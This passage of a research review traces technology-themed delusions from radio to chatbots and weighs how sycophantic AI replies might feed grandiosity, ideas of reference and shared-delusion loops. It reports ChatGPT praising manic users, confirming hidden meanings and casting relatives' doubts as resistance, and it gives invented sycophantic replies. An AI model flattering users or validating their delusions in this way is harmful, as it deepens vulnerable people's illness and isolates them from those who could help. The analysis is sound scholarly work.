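Škodlar and colleagues also found that the share of patients with "first-rank" symptoms rose strikingly after psychiatrists in Slovenia took up the ideas of Kurt Schneider in the 1950s. Schneider, a German psychiatrist, had listed these symptoms because he thought they pointed to schizophrenia. His ideas are unlikely to have changed patients' symptoms, so doctors had probably started to ask about these experiences and write them down. Schneider's list includes the feeling that an outside force controls one's thoughts or actions, and delusions of outside control are among those that Škodlar and colleagues found rising after television arrived. Some of that rise may therefore reflect a change in what doctors recorded. The earlier rise, after radio arrived, came before Schneider's influence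 but is based on only a few dozen records.

In *Delusion content across the 20th century in an American psychiatric hospital*, Cannon and Kramer (2012) examined the records of 102 patients discharged from a Pennsylvania state hospital between 1913 and 1999. Of these patients, 78 had persecutory delusions and about a fifth had grandiose ones. The content reflected the news of the time, with patients worrying about syphilis in the early 1900s, Germans during the Second World War and Communists during the Cold War.

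The evidence on technology is weaker than later writers suggest. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* says the Pennsylvania study found a rise across the century in delusions about radio, television, telephones and radar. Cannon and Kramer do mention technology as a recent theme. But when they compared patients discharged before and after 1950, they found significant increases only in general persecutory delusions and delusions of being spied on. Only twelve patients had delusions of being spied on. The discharge dates also don't show when the delusions began. Patients in the earlier half had stayed for more than twelve years on average, so a man who left in 1948 may have formed his delusion in the 1930s.

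Religious content changes too. A study covering 80 years at one hospital found that saints and angels had disappeared from patients' delusions and hallucinations by 2012, although contact with God was about as common as before. *Nature of Persecutors and Their Behaviors in the Delusions of Schizophrenia*, a Korean study, compared patients from 1996–2000 with patients from 2006–2010 and found no overall difference in who the persecutors were or what they did. The researchers thought ten years might be too short for a change to appear.

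The Slovenian and American records also contain a result that does not fit the strict form of pathoplasticity. If culture changed only the details of delusions, the share of patients with persecutory delusions should have stayed about the same, but it rose in both places in the later part of the century. Changes in record-keeping may explain some of this. If the rise was real, though, social change can affect which kind of delusion people develop as well as who appears in it. A chatbot that flatters its users might similarly make some of them more likely to develop grandiose delusions.

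### From the internet to social media

In 1997, Tan and colleagues described a man with schizophrenia who believed that a neighbour was publishing his personal details online and that the internet controlled his life. *'Internet Delusions'*, a 2005 paper by the psychologist Vaughan Bell and colleagues, described four patients with delusions about the internet. Patients used the internet to explain odd experiences, such as hearing voices, or believed their persecutors worked through it.

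Bell's team thought the internet had done more than provide a theme. In one patient it had contributed to the delusion's origin, and in two others their knowledge of the internet seemed to limit the type of delusion that formed. The fourth patient's therapist used it in treatment. Mind Hacks' *internet delusions* (2005) describes a woman from the series who began to have paranoid thoughts and then used a search engine to look up an ingredient on a chewing gum packet. Her suspicion came first, as Tausk would have expected. But unlike a radio, a search engine could return material about that particular suspicion.

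In 2006, Lerner and colleagues reported two Israeli patients with internet delusions, which they considered modified delusions of persecution, broadcasting and control rather than anything new. They and others had also met patients who had such delusions but had never become familiar with computers. These patients are strong evidence for pathoplasticity, since using a technology can hardly have made someone ill if they barely used it. They must have picked up the idea of the internet from the culture around them.

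In *Ever-present threats from information technology*, Mason, Stevenson and Freedman (2014) found no consensus on whether internet delusions were a separate type. They also surveyed 181 people from outside the clinic to see whether "cyber-paranoia" was distinct from ordinary suspiciousness. Among the 131 who did not work in information technology, scores on the two were almost uncorrelated. But this may be because plenty of unsuspicious people would agree with some of the cyber-paranoia items, such as that computers are changing children's brains for the worse and that terrorists will find new ways to use the internet.

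According to Mason and colleagues, almost all the patients with internet delusions in the published reports knew little about the technology. People who do not understand a device can easily read a threat into its ordinary behaviour. This explanation does not fit the chatbot cases, because most of those patients were used to AI or knew how it worked.

The closest forerunners of the chatbot cases are three Israeli patients with no psychiatric history, whom Nitzan and colleagues described in 2011. Their psychosis was tied to intense relationships with strangers on social networks, in which they lost a clear sense of the boundary between themselves and the other person. The patients were lonely or had recently lost someone, and they had little experience with computers. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* lists loneliness and digital illiteracy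 as risk factors based on this report, but three patients are too few to support that. Loneliness could also have caused both the online relationship and the illness. Still, these patients are a better precedent for chatbots than a patient who hears a message in a radio broadcast, because they had been well before and someone was writing back to them.

The "Truman Show delusion" is named after a 1998 film about a man who does not know that his whole life is a television programme. Joel and Ian Gold, who described five patients in 2012, defined it as the conviction that others are filming one's life and broadcasting it. All five patients mentioned the film. The delusion is persecutory because the patient believes everyone around them is in on the secret, referential because ordinary events seem staged for their benefit, and grandiose because they believe they are the star of a show that the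 whole world watches. Gold and Gold considered it a new version of old themes, and argued that the basic motifs of delusion are universal and few.

The largest recent count is a 2025 study by Burns and colleagues of 228 adults in an outpatient programme for psychosis at the University of California, Los Angeles. They read the notes on every patient who enrolled between December 2016 and May 2024. Of the 201 patients with delusions, 104 mentioned new technology when describing them. The most common belief, which 40 patients held, was that someone had hacked their phone, computer or Wi-Fi. Others feared hidden cameras or implanted chips, or believed that social media contained messages meant for them. Eleven had a version of the Truman Show delusion.

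Many of these beliefs grew out of real but harmless events. One woman became frightened when the Twitter app on her phone changed its name to X, and a man grew suspicious because his router had reset twice. Older technology still appeared as well. One patient thought she was tuning into a "radio frequency" and took this as proof that she was on a reality show.

The odds that a patient had a technology-related delusion rose by about 15% with each later year of admission, which would multiply the odds by about 2.7 over seven years. But the 95% confidence interval for the yearly increase runs from 1% to 31%, so the seven-year change could be anywhere from almost none to more than sixfold. Burns and colleagues also concede that the programme's staff may have become more aware of technology delusions and asked about them more often, which is the same problem as with Schneider's symptoms.

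The study's data end in May 2024, the month OpenAI released GPT-4o, and most of the disputed cases occurred later. None of the main themes that Burns and colleagues describe involves a conversation with a chatbot. Their results show how readily people with psychosis incorporate new technology into their delusions, but those results are limited as evidence about chatbots.

### Rulings on AI in Quebec

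A more recent set of cases concerns AI itself. Hudon and Pagé (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Centrality in Psychotic Delusions and Violence Risk in Forensic Psychiatry*, searched a database of Quebec court and tribunal decisions up to the end of 2025. They found 29 rulings about people with psychosis whose delusions involved AI. In 14 of them the person believed that AI was spying on them, torturing them or otherwise harming them, and in 12 that it controlled their thoughts, their actions or the events of their lives. In eight the person claimed to have created or mastered AI, or to understand it as nobody else did. Seven involved a belief about reality as a whole, for example that the world is a simulation. Many rulings fit several of these categories.

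Most of this would have been familiar to Haslam. The judges and tribunals also seem to have seen little new in it, because they based their decisions mainly on matters such as past violence, drug use and whether the person accepted treatment. Violence was somewhat more common where AI was at the centre of the delusion (12 of 15 rulings) than where it was not (8 of 14), but with so few cases the difference could easily be due to chance.

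The study is a rough guide at best. Hudon and Pagé counted delusions about surveillance technology and algorithms as well as AI in the narrower sense, and they did not measure how often two readers would code the rulings the same way. Some of their totals also conflict. One table has 23 rulings that mention poor insight, and another has 21. Persecutory delusions are overrepresented in the sample, since a person who thinks a machine is torturing him is more likely to come before a tribunal than someone who thinks he invented it. A ruling that somebody had delusions about AI also does not establish that the person had ever talked to a chatbot.

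### New content or a new form

With enough patients and enough technology, the pathoplasticity view is almost impossible to refute. Patients talking about chatbots is taken to confirm it, but nobody counts it as contrary evidence when some still talk about radio frequencies. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age*, which favours the view, acknowledges this circularity. It suggests that a fair test would require researchers to predict in advance which themes will appear and disappear with which technologies. None of the studies it covers did this.

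The record studies also include only people who were already patients, so they can't show whether a technology made people ill. Suppose the share of a hospital's patients with delusions about radio rises from zero to a third. Radio may have replaced witches and telegraphs in the delusions of people who would have been ill anyway, or it may have made some people ill who would otherwise have stayed well. The share could look the same in both cases. Telling them apart would require knowing how many people in the whole population fell ill, and how many of them would have done so without radio.

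A different objection is that technology can alter the experience of a delusion as well as its subject. The psychiatrists Dusan Hirjak and Thomas Fuchs made this case from three patients who felt that machines controlled their thoughts, movements and feelings. Hirjak and Fuchs (2010), in *Delusions of technical alien control*, asked why machines should suit such patients so well, and picked out four features of modern technology:

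- Its workings are hidden from the user.
- It acts across any distance.
- It easily produces sights and sounds that seem real.
- It makes mental events look like objects, so that a thought becomes something a device could store or send.

People with schizophrenia often say that their thoughts seem to come from somewhere else, or to be open to others at a distance, so a machine is a ready way for them to describe what they already feel. *Psycho Machine* traces this attraction to machines from electromagnetism and the telegraph to film, radio, lasers and the internet.

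Chatbots have all four features. Few users know how a chatbot produces its replies, it is available anywhere at any hour, its sentences read as if a person had written them, and it turns private thoughts into text on a screen. But the argument mainly explains why patients choose machines. It does not establish that the result is a new kind of delusion. A man who believes that a laser controls his arm has a delusion of control, as Matthews did. Other psychiatrists have made bolder proposals, including that delusions about implanted chips are a syndrome specific to our culture, but most later writers have seen these delusions as variants of old forms.

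Part of the disagreement is about what "form" means. If it means the kind of delusion, such as persecutory or grandiose, then neither the internet nor chatbots have produced a new one. If it also covers how a belief takes shape and what keeps it going, chatbots may well differ from earlier technology, because they reply. Matthews's persecutors also talked back to him, and he reported their remarks in detail, but nobody else could hear them, whereas the London man's doctors could read what ChatGPT had told him.

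### From persecution to praise

Tausk summarized the older cases by saying that the machine "serves to persecute the patient". In these delusions, enemies operated the machine, and he believed they were always men and most often the patient's doctors. Since then, patients have made similar complaints about radio waves, implants and hacked phones. ChatGPT, by contrast, gave the Danish student and the London man a lot of praise.

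The available counts point the same way, although the groups differ and a patient can have both kinds of delusion.

| Source | Group | Persecutory | Grandiose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cannon and Kramer | 102 hospital patients, discharged 1913–1999 | 76% | 20% |
| Burns and colleagues | 201 deluded outpatients, 2016–2024 | 48% | 19% |
| Hudon and Pagé | 29 rulings on AI-themed delusions, to 2025 | 48% (AI as persecutor) | 28% (AI as the person's creation or special domain) |
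| valethrum | 20 press cases of chatbot-associated delusion | No count | 75% |

Earlier delusions about technology could also be grandiose. Haslam wrote that Matthews was sometimes "an automaton" moved by others and sometimes "the Emperor of the whole world", issuing proclamations to disobedient subjects. Even his beliefs about persecution implied that he was important. He thought that every gang in London had risen against him because he was warning ministers of a plot to cripple the navy. Tausk's patient Josef H. felt electric currents running through his body and declared with pride that he produced them himself. The chatbot cases are unusual because the praise comes from the chatbot. Matthews believed that the air loom tormented him, and his idea that he was emperor did not come from it.

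The obvious explanation is that chatbots, unlike radios, were trained on people's approval. But at least two other explanations are compatible with the view that chatbots add only content.

One difference between these patients is their diagnosis. The Slovenian patients all had schizophrenia, most of the UCLA patients had schizophrenia or a related disorder, and only 9% of the Pennsylvania patients had a diagnosis of mania. The Danish and London patients were both manic. Manic people claimed to have great missions long before chatbots existed, so comparing them with people who have schizophrenia is bound to make the chatbot look like a source of grandiosity.

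Frightened people also stop using the technology they fear. One of the UCLA patients refused to use his phone at home, and another, who feared that people were tracking him, tore his home apart and threw out all his electronics. Someone who decides that a chatbot is spying on him will probably close it, but someone who concludes from its replies that he is a prophet has every reason to continue, and will eventually have the hundreds of pages of conversation that interest doctors and reporters. A collection of cases in which delusions grew during heavy chatbot use will therefore include few people who are afraid of chatbots, whatever the chatbots write.

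Persecutory delusions do appear when people keep using chatbots. ChatGPT helped one man find hidden threats in a restaurant receipt. When the Californian woman relapsed, she believed that ChatGPT was working against her, so her delusion had become somewhat more like the type that Tausk described. One patient's relapse is not enough evidence to show whether the newer, less flattering model caused this change.

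A fairer test would compare manic patients who had used chatbots heavily with manic patients of the same age who had not. If the two groups were equally grandiose and equally sure of themselves, the chatbots would have contributed little beyond the content of the delusions. If the chatbot users were more grandiose or slower to give up their beliefs, the chatbots' replies might be responsible, though the most grandiose patients may also be more likely to use chatbots heavily.

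## The view that chatbots feed ideas of reference

On one view, chatbots feed ideas of reference better than any earlier medium because their replies really are addressed to the user. A chatbot produces each reply in answer to the user's message, and probably nobody else will ever read it. A newscaster speaks to everyone who is watching, so a patient who believes that the newscaster is speaking to him personally is wrong. On this view, a chatbot's replies do more than supply the content of a delusion.

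### From self-consciousness to delusion

Most people occasionally have ideas of reference. For example, a man walks into a café just as a table bursts out laughing, and briefly wonders whether the joke is about him. Senín Calderón, Rodríguez Testal and colleagues (2016), in *Ideas de referencia de observación y comunicación*, treat such thoughts as part of the automatic social thinking people use to adjust their behaviour to a situation. The thoughts also occur in depression, anxiety and some personality disorders, and they suggest serious illness mainly when they persist. An idea of reference becomes a delusion of reference when nobody can persuade the person that it is wrong.

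Psychologists measure the milder forms with the Referential Thinking Scale, a list of 34 statements that people mark true or false. One is about often thinking that people in the street are talking about you. The average person in the general population marks about four as true. *Examining the structure of ideas of reference in clinical and community samples*, which covers 9,447 people, found that scores were higher between the ages of 11 and 20 than in adults, and that they fell gradually before levelling off in the twenties.

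Ideas of reference can be pleasant. In *Unpleasant and pleasant referential thinking*, Cicero and Kerns (2011) asked 322 American students to rate how good or bad each of the scale's 34 experiences had felt. The students found 20 of them more pleasant than unpleasant. They particularly liked the thought that a radio DJ was playing songs specifically for them, or that somebody had written a favourite song with them in mind. The most unpleasant was the thought that traffic lights turn red because one is in a hurry. Pleasant ideas of reference correlated less strongly with paranoia (0.36) than unpleasant ones did (0.57). So a source that only praises people could still feed ideas of reference.

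In 2005 Startup and Startup divided delusions of reference into two kinds. In delusions of communication, the patient believes others are sending him messages through hints, gestures, clothes or the media, or by arranging objects for him to find. In delusions of observation, he believes others are watching him, following him or spreading rumours about him. Startup and Startup linked delusions of observation to persecutory delusions and regarded delusions of communication as delusions of reference proper.

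The chatbot argument concerns ideas of communication. If messages make people feel special, as the argument claims, these ideas should be associated with grandiosity, but the evidence is mixed. Senín Calderón and colleagues sorted the scale's statements in two ways and compared the answers of 39 patients with psychotic disorders. Ideas of observation were associated with both suspicion and grandiosity in both sortings. Ideas of communication were associated with suspicion in both sortings but with grandiosity in only one. With so few patients, that difference may mean little.

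Delusions of reference tend to occur together with grandiose, religious and persecutory ones. For *Delusion as embodied emotion* (2026), Ritunnano, Littlemore and colleagues interviewed ten people in Britain who were being treated for a first episode of psychosis. All ten had had persecutory delusions, nine had had delusions of reference, and nine had had grandiose or religious ones. Each had more than one theme. One theme could plausibly lead to another, since a person who is sure that the television is sending him messages will want to know why it picked him.

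For patients, clinicians can use the Ideas of Reference Interview Scale. García-León, Fuentes-Claramonte and colleagues (2025), in *Are delusions and/or referentiality associated with aberrant reward prediction error (RPE) signaling?*, describe its four ratings:

- how far such ideas pervade the patient's daily life
- how likely the patient thinks it is that the experience was directed at them in particular
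- how firmly they hold to their interpretation
- how often it happened in the past month

The second rating makes little sense for a chatbot's reply, because a patient who is certain the reply was for him is right. The interviewer would learn more by asking who he thinks was behind it and why that person wanted to reach him.

### Aberrant salience

The best-known explanation of how ideas of reference arise is the aberrant salience hypothesis, which Kapur (2003) set out in *Psychosis as a State of Aberrant Salience*. On his account, dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, gives things salience, meaning that they grab attention and influence what a person does. Normally the brain releases dopamine in response to something that matters, such as a sign of food or danger. In psychosis, Kapur proposed, the brain also releases it at the wrong moments, and whatever the person is looking at or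 thinking about then feels important.

Suppose a woman watching the news can't take her eyes off the newscaster's lapel pin. Anyone might have such a moment, and it would normally pass, but hers keeps coming back, attached to one thing after another, for days or even years. Kapur quotes a patient who "became fascinated by the little insignificant things around me". The woman feels that something in the world has changed, and she is anxious because she can't work out what.

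Then she decides that the police are using the pin to signal to her. This explanation relieves her because it makes sense of everything that has puzzled her. Her own life and culture determine what the explanation is. Kapur suggests that a patient in Toronto might blame the Royal Canadian Mounted Police. From then on, the belief guides her attention, and she finds more evidence for it in headlines and the glances of strangers. Much as in Tausk's account, the strange experience comes first and the story about it comes last.

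The hypothesis also explains why antipsychotics, which block dopamine, work gradually. According to Kapur, they weaken the feeling of importance but leave the idea in place, so at first patients often say only that the idea doesn't bother them as much.

Later research has been critical of the biology. McKenna (2017), in *The Salience Theory of Delusions*, finds the explanation of referential delusions compelling but thinks the hypothesis explains other kinds much less well. It does not explain why so many delusions are bizarre. It also implies that a strange mood or a sense of reference always comes first, but often neither does.

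There is some evidence of excess dopamine. McKenna describes a study of 24 people with early signs of psychosis, whose brains took up 6.3% more of a dopamine precursor in the striatum, a region involved in reward, than those of 12 healthy people. If patients attach too much importance to things, part of the striatum might also respond more strongly when they see a cue that promises a reward. But a meta-analysis of 23 studies that scanned people playing for money found that it responds less in patients. One possible defence is that neutral cues also feel important to patients. This would shrink the measured response, because researchers subtract the response to a neutral cue from the response to a reward cue. McKenna found only a hint of this, in one small study.

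García-León and colleagues tested Kapur's hypothesis on delusions directly. In a scanner, 78 patients with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder repeatedly chose one of two symbols, some of which paid out a ten-cent coin more often than others. The researchers measured how strongly each patient's brain responded to the gap between expected and actual reward, a signal dopamine is thought to carry. The signal was weaker in several regions in patients with worse delusions, and in patients with more pervasive ideas of reference, whereas Kapur's hypothesis suggests it should be stronger. The researchers mention that chaotic dopamine activity might obscure the signal, and all the patients were taking antipsychotics.

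Other recent work is mostly critical. *20 years of aberrant salience in psychosis* finds Kapur's specific predictions "lacking" and prefers theories in which dopamine affects how people revise their beliefs under uncertainty. In *Refining mechanistic models of hallucinations for enhanced translatability*, computer models based on reward learning explained hallucinations poorly. *The association between aberrant salience and psychotic experiences in general population twins* cites two earlier studies that linked aberrant salience to mild psychotic experiences and two similar ones that did not. *Targeting the Roots of Psychosis*, by contrast, still treats aberrant salience as central to the illness.

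Kapur's description of what patients go through has held up better than his account of the brain. The chatbot argument depends only on the description, in which a person feels that something is significant, looks for an explanation and then for confirmation.

### Televisions, playlists and posts

*Can delusions be understood linguistically?* distinguishes between seeing a message where there is none and taking a real message to others as being about oneself. The woman with the lapel pin makes the first mistake, because the pin carries no message. A man who hears a newscaster say "good evening" and thinks the greeting is for him alone makes the second. The Danish student's belief that politicians were using the media to ask for his help could have involved either mistake.

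Social media has produced similar beliefs. Among the UCLA outpatients with technology-related delusions, about a quarter had delusions involving social media. One man believed that his Spotify playlists contained special messages for him. A woman thought an acquaintance was sending her coded messages by changing the photos on a Facebook profile. Others believed that celebrities were contacting them through posts, that Instagram was responding to their thoughts as they had them, or that God was speaking to them through YouTube.

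People who are not patients have such experiences too. *Psychotic-like experiences among university female students in Qatar* reports that six students had felt a few times in their lives that something on social media or television was a message for them. Three thought the messages came from God, to comfort them when they were sad. The study classes these experiences as delusions of reference, which seems too strong, since one student said only that they were "maybe" messages and another said most people believed the same.

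A personalised feed is partway between a broadcast and a conversation. Spotify chooses songs for each listener, so the man with the playlists was right that something had selected them for him. His mistake was to think that the selection contained a message. *Technology-Themed Persecutory and Related Presentations of Delusions in the Digital Age* links feeds mainly to beliefs about surveillance, because their selections can be accurate enough to feel like spying. It links chatbots more to beliefs about personal messages. But several of the UCLA patients found personal messages in feeds, which suggests that the division is less clear than that.

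### When the message really is for the user

In an invented example, a man tells a chatbot with a memory feature that his late grandmother loved herons. Weeks later, while wondering whether to leave his job, he sees a heron by the canal and asks the chatbot whether it means anything. The chatbot replies that his grandmother's favourite bird has appeared just when he needs guidance, that this is hardly a coincidence, and that something larger is calling him.

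The man is right that the reply is for him and that it uses a true fact about his life. But the reply contains two errors. The first is the claim that the heron is hardly a coincidence. Herons fish in canals, and he has probably walked past others on days when he had nothing to decide. The second is the claim that something is calling him. The caller is unnamed, so he has to supply one, perhaps his grandmother, God or the chatbot itself.

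If he had seen the heron in a television documentary and thought it was a sign, a friend could have pointed out that a million other people saw it too. That argument does not work against the chatbot's reply. The friend would have to explain that a program can mention his grandmother without knowing her as a person would, that he wrote to it first, so it did not choose him, and that it might well have given the same answer about a kingfisher. He could check the last point by turning off the memory feature and asking about a different bird and a different grandmother.

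So a chatbot user can be right to think "this is meant for me", which would be a television viewer's mistake, and then go wrong in thinking "someone chose me and knows". Beliefs about an unseen someone are very common in delusions. Pappa, Raihani and Bell (2025), in *Who Are People with Psychosis Delusional about?*, examined the records of 205 deluded patients in south London, and more than four in five mentioned a particular person or other being. Relatives were the most common, but about one in eight of these figures was religious, such as God, Jesus or the devil.

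The published cases contain parts of this pattern. The Danish student felt that ChatGPT knew him. In the restaurant receipt case, the program's own output contained the traditional mistake of finding a message where there was none, whereas a newspaper could never have confirmed to a patient that its headlines were about him.

In Kapur's sequence, a chatbot could therefore supply the explanation and then the confirmation. It might also prolong a feeling that would otherwise pass. Kapur thought that ordinary moments of odd significance differ from psychotic ones because they soon fade. The man by the canal would probably forget the heron by dinner if he told nobody, but he may not if the chatbot brings it up again the following week. Even someone with normal dopamine might then develop a lasting idea of reference. This is speculation, but it matters a good deal to whether chatbots can make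 healthy people ill.

### Why most users draw no such conclusion

The obvious reply is that people have always received personal messages. Friends write letters, priests and teachers remember what people tell them, and shops send emails that begin with the customer's name. Hardly anyone concludes from this that a higher power has chosen them, and most chatbot users don't either. Personal address is therefore not enough to produce a delusion of reference, nor is it necessary, since patients have found messages in radio broadcasts and number plates.

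Supporters of the view can accept all this, since something can make a delusion more likely without being necessary or sufficient. An objection based on Kapur's account is harder to answer. He holds that people form delusions to explain a feeling of significance that has no obvious cause, but the chatbot's mention of the grandmother has an obvious cause, because the man told it about her. A radio presenter who suddenly mentioned her would be far more disturbing. A chatbot that really does address users personally might therefore make ideas of reference less likely, at least for users who know what the program has stored. The risk would be greatest for those who have forgotten what they told it or never knew that it kept anything.

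Human correspondents also differ from chatbots in ways unrelated to personal address. A friend who received forty letters about herons would get bored, disagree or start to worry. If this is why letters seldom lead to delusions, then chatbots are dangerous mostly because they are patient and sycophantic, and much less because their replies are personal.

An experiment could separate the two. Researchers could ask healthy volunteers to discuss a recent coincidence with a chatbot, after assigning them at random to one of four versions:

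| | Reply says the coincidence means something | Reply gives an ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Uses personal details** | Address and confirmation | Address only |
| **Uses no personal details** | Confirmation only | Neither |

Afterwards the volunteers would rate how sure they were that the coincidence was meant for them and that someone was behind it. If personal details raised these ratings even when the reply gave an ordinary explanation, the view would have good support. If only the confirming replies raised them, a horoscope might do as much harm as a chatbot that remembers details of the user's life. Personal details might also matter only in combination with confirmation, which would fit the example of the heron best. The results might not apply to people with psychosis, and it would be unethical to test the confirming replies on them.

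For patients, researchers would have to rely on chat logs to see whether a patient already believed that outside events carried messages before the chatbot first agreed that they did. Researchers could also give the Referential Thinking Scale to new users of chatbots and of personalised feeds, and repeat it some months later. If the view is right, ideas of communication should increase more among the chatbot users, with less change in ideas of observation. The two groups would need to be the same age, because teenagers have more ideas of reference than adults whether or not they use chatbots.

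## The view that the chatbot is a partner in a shared delusion

The people around someone with a delusion usually don't share it. Occasionally, though, a wife, sister or child comes to hold the same belief, and the two defend it against everyone else. Nineteenth-century French psychiatrists called this *folie à deux*, "madness of two". Some psychiatrists now use it as a model for the chatbot cases, with the chatbot in the place of the second person.

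### Folie à deux since 1877

People described cases of folie à deux before the condition had that name. According to *Crime and Folie À Deux*, a review that Cambridge University Press put online in 2018, William Harvey noted a case in 1651 and Kenelm Digby described another in 1658. Charles Lasègue and Jules Falret gave the classic account in 1877. In their view, an active partner, the more intelligent and authoritative of the two, created the delusion and imposed it on a passive one. They thought the passive partner was "absurdly credulous" and not truly psychotic, so they regarded folie à deux as more a social phenomenon than a psychiatric one.

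Psychiatrists now call the two people the primary and the secondary. In *Folie a deux*, Haqqi, Ali and colleagues (2012) still describe a relationship of domination and submission, in which the pair live close together and fairly isolated from others.

Later writers divided the condition into subtypes. Arnone, Patel and Tan (2006) list four of them in *The nosological significance of Folie à Deux*. Folie imposée is Lasègue and Falret's version, in which the secondary gives up the belief once the two are apart. In folie simultanée, two predisposed people become deluded at about the same time and influence each other. In folie communiquée, the secondary resists the delusion for a long time, then adopts it and keeps it even after separation. In folie induite, someone already deluded takes on another patient's delusions as well.

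Arnone and colleagues compared 42 cases of shared delusion published between 1993 and 2005 with 61 from an earlier review of cases going back to 1942. Nearly all the newer pairs were relatives or couples. Social isolation was reported in 27 of the 42 newer cases and 53 of the 61 older ones.

The secondaries were less healthy than Lasègue and Falret had supposed. Twelve of the 42 secondaries in the newer cases had a psychiatric diagnosis of their own, most often schizophrenia, compared with 48 of 54 in the older cases. The difference is so large that the two reviews probably counted differently. Arnone and colleagues suggest that living with a deluded person may only have triggered a psychiatric disorder that the secondaries would have developed anyway.

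If the secondary were merely credulous, separating the pair should be enough. But only 8 of the 42 secondaries were treated with separation alone, and most received medication. In *Folie à deux*, Kumar, Subramanyam and colleagues (2005) likewise write that most patients need several treatments, including separation. This is weak evidence that separation alone is not enough, because a doctor who prescribes an antipsychotic on the first day never finds out whether separation would have worked by itself. However, Arnone and colleagues had also shown in earlier work that the symptoms do not always disappear when the two people are apart.

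DSM-IV called the diagnosis "shared psychotic disorder" and ICD-10 called it "induced delusional disorder". *Folie À Trois*, a report on a patient who shared her delusion with her sister and with another patient on the ward, sets out the DSM-IV criteria. The delusion had to develop in a close relationship with someone who already had a delusion of similar content. It also could not be better explained by another psychotic disorder, a mood disorder with psychotic features, a drug or a medical condition. DSM-5 dropped the diagnosis and kept only a mention of delusional symptoms in the partner of somebody with delusional disorder. Nielsen and Osler (2026) point out in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that ICD-11 has no separate category for it either.

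The chatbot theory also draws on a diagnosis that psychiatrists have never understood very well. Marotte and Dantin (2026), in *Folie à deux*, describe a small literature made up mainly of case studies, and they consider the frequency of the condition hard to assess.

### Round the loop

In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány and colleagues call the feedback loop they describe "bidirectional belief amplification", because the belief grows stronger on both sides of the conversation. They use "belief" as shorthand for a chatbot's capacity to play the part of somebody who believes something, and don't claim that it really believes anything.

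In an invented example, a piano tuner notices that a certain chord seems to calm her customers. She asks a chatbot whether the chord could really have this effect. The chatbot replies that this is a perceptive observation and that many cultures have used sound in healing. The second statement is true but has nothing to do with her chord. She takes the reply as the opinion of a well-informed outsider and, like most people, gives more weight to the part that supports her idea.

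In her next message she goes from asking whether the chord does anything to stating that it heals people, and she asks what else it might do. The model has to continue a text in which the chord heals and the chatbot has already been encouraging. It replies that the chord is a discovery, gives it a name and suggests how it might act on the nervous system. She had thought of none of this. She starts to use the name, and remembers a customer whose migraine went away while she was working.

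Then her husband tells her that pianos don't cure migraines, and she reports this to the chatbot. It replies that new ideas often meet resistance from the people closest to us. If it had agreed with her husband, she could have objected, and Dohnány and colleagues note that chatbots tend to change their position too readily when a user challenges them. She starts spending her evenings with the chatbot and stops discussing the chord with her husband, who was the person most likely to break the loop.

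By this point the belief contains her observation, the chatbot's name for it and a theory that neither of them started with. She may also believe that the chatbot understands her better than her husband does. Dohnány and colleagues think the loop strengthens this kind of belief too, and that it makes the chatbot's next reply more persuasive.

To see whether such a loop could occur, they had copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini talk to each other. One copy played an office worker, with varying levels of paranoia, whose team had gone to lunch without inviting them. Another played a chatbot with one of six personalities, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. Across 300 conversations of ten turns each, a more paranoid message from either side predicted a more paranoid answer from the other. The user's effect on the chatbot (a regression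 coefficient of 0.45) was slightly larger than the chatbot's effect on the user (0.37).

The first of these numbers is reasonable evidence that GPT-4o-mini adapts to a paranoid user. The second is not evidence about people, because the "user" was also GPT-4o-mini, with the same tendency to continue whatever text it was given. The experimenters had also instructed some of the chatbots to reinforce paranoia. Dohnány and colleagues accept that simulated users can reveal little about human thinking. They report seeing similar dynamics in patients with emerging psychosis and mania at their clinics in Britain, but give no details about them.

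Other groups describe much the same loop. Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues (2025) adopt the phrase "single-person echo chamber" for it in *The Psychogenic Machine*. Morrin and colleagues propose a model of "recursive reinforcement" and think people with psychosis may be especially quick to sense a mind behind a chatbot's human-like manner. Dupré (2026), in *New Paper Proposes What Really Causes AI Psychosis*, reports on a paper by psychiatrists in London and Germany, which adds that chatbots copy the way a user writes. People who talk alike tend to trust each other, so a chatbot that has picked up the tuner's vocabulary may seem to share her view of the world.

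Morrin's group calls the long-term result "epistemic drift". Nielsen and Osler quote the group's definition of it as a "progressive weakening of confidence in shared reality or accepted knowledge structures". Somebody might come to trust the chatbot over every other source, or lose interest in what other people know. The tuner would be drifting if she stopped looking up migraines in medical books because the books didn't mention her chord.

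### Catching an elated mood

The loop might also affect mood. Clinicians have long noticed that people around a manic patient can get caught up in the patient's high spirits and laugh along. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* compares this "infectious gaiety" to the way chatbots go along with grandiose claims. It also reproduces a scheme by the psychologists Freeman and Garety, in which elated mood leads to thoughts of success and achievement, which in turn lead to grandiose delusions.

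This kind of contagion has limits between two people. A nurse who laughs along with a patient goes home when the shift ends. A chatbot has no mood, but it copies the user's tone, so an excited message tends to get an excited answer. The user then sees their own elation in what look like somebody else's words. This may have happened to the London man, whom ChatGPT praised more as his claims grew.

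Mania seldom appears in the older literature on shared delusions. Among the primaries in the newer cases that Arnone and colleagues reviewed, 28 diagnoses were of delusional disorder or schizophrenia, three were of bipolar disorder and one was of mania. Part of the reason may be that a manic episode usually ends within months, whereas the secondaries had been exposed to the primary's illness for about six years on average (although another figure in the same table conflicts with this). If a chatbot can take a user from a first remark to a conviction in four weeks, a manic episode would last long enough for a shared delusion to form.

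There is little evidence that a chatbot can raise a manic person's mood. Dohnány and colleagues cite a study in which the emotional tone of a chatbot's replies influenced how users rated their own mood, but a slightly better mood is far from mania. It would help to know whether manic patients sleep less after an evening with an enthusiastic chatbot than after one with a dull chatbot.

### A rational user and a sycophantic chatbot

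The piano tuner makes several mistakes in reasoning. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) asked whether the loop can occur without such mistakes. They built a mathematical model of a user who reasons perfectly by Bayes' rule, which specifies how much a piece of evidence should change a probability.

The user in the model wants to settle a question that has one true and one false answer. She begins undecided, at 50%, and learns about the question only from the chatbot. Each round of conversation has four steps:

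1. The user states an opinion. She picks each answer as often as she believes it, so at 70% confidence in the false answer she states it 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts. Each has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
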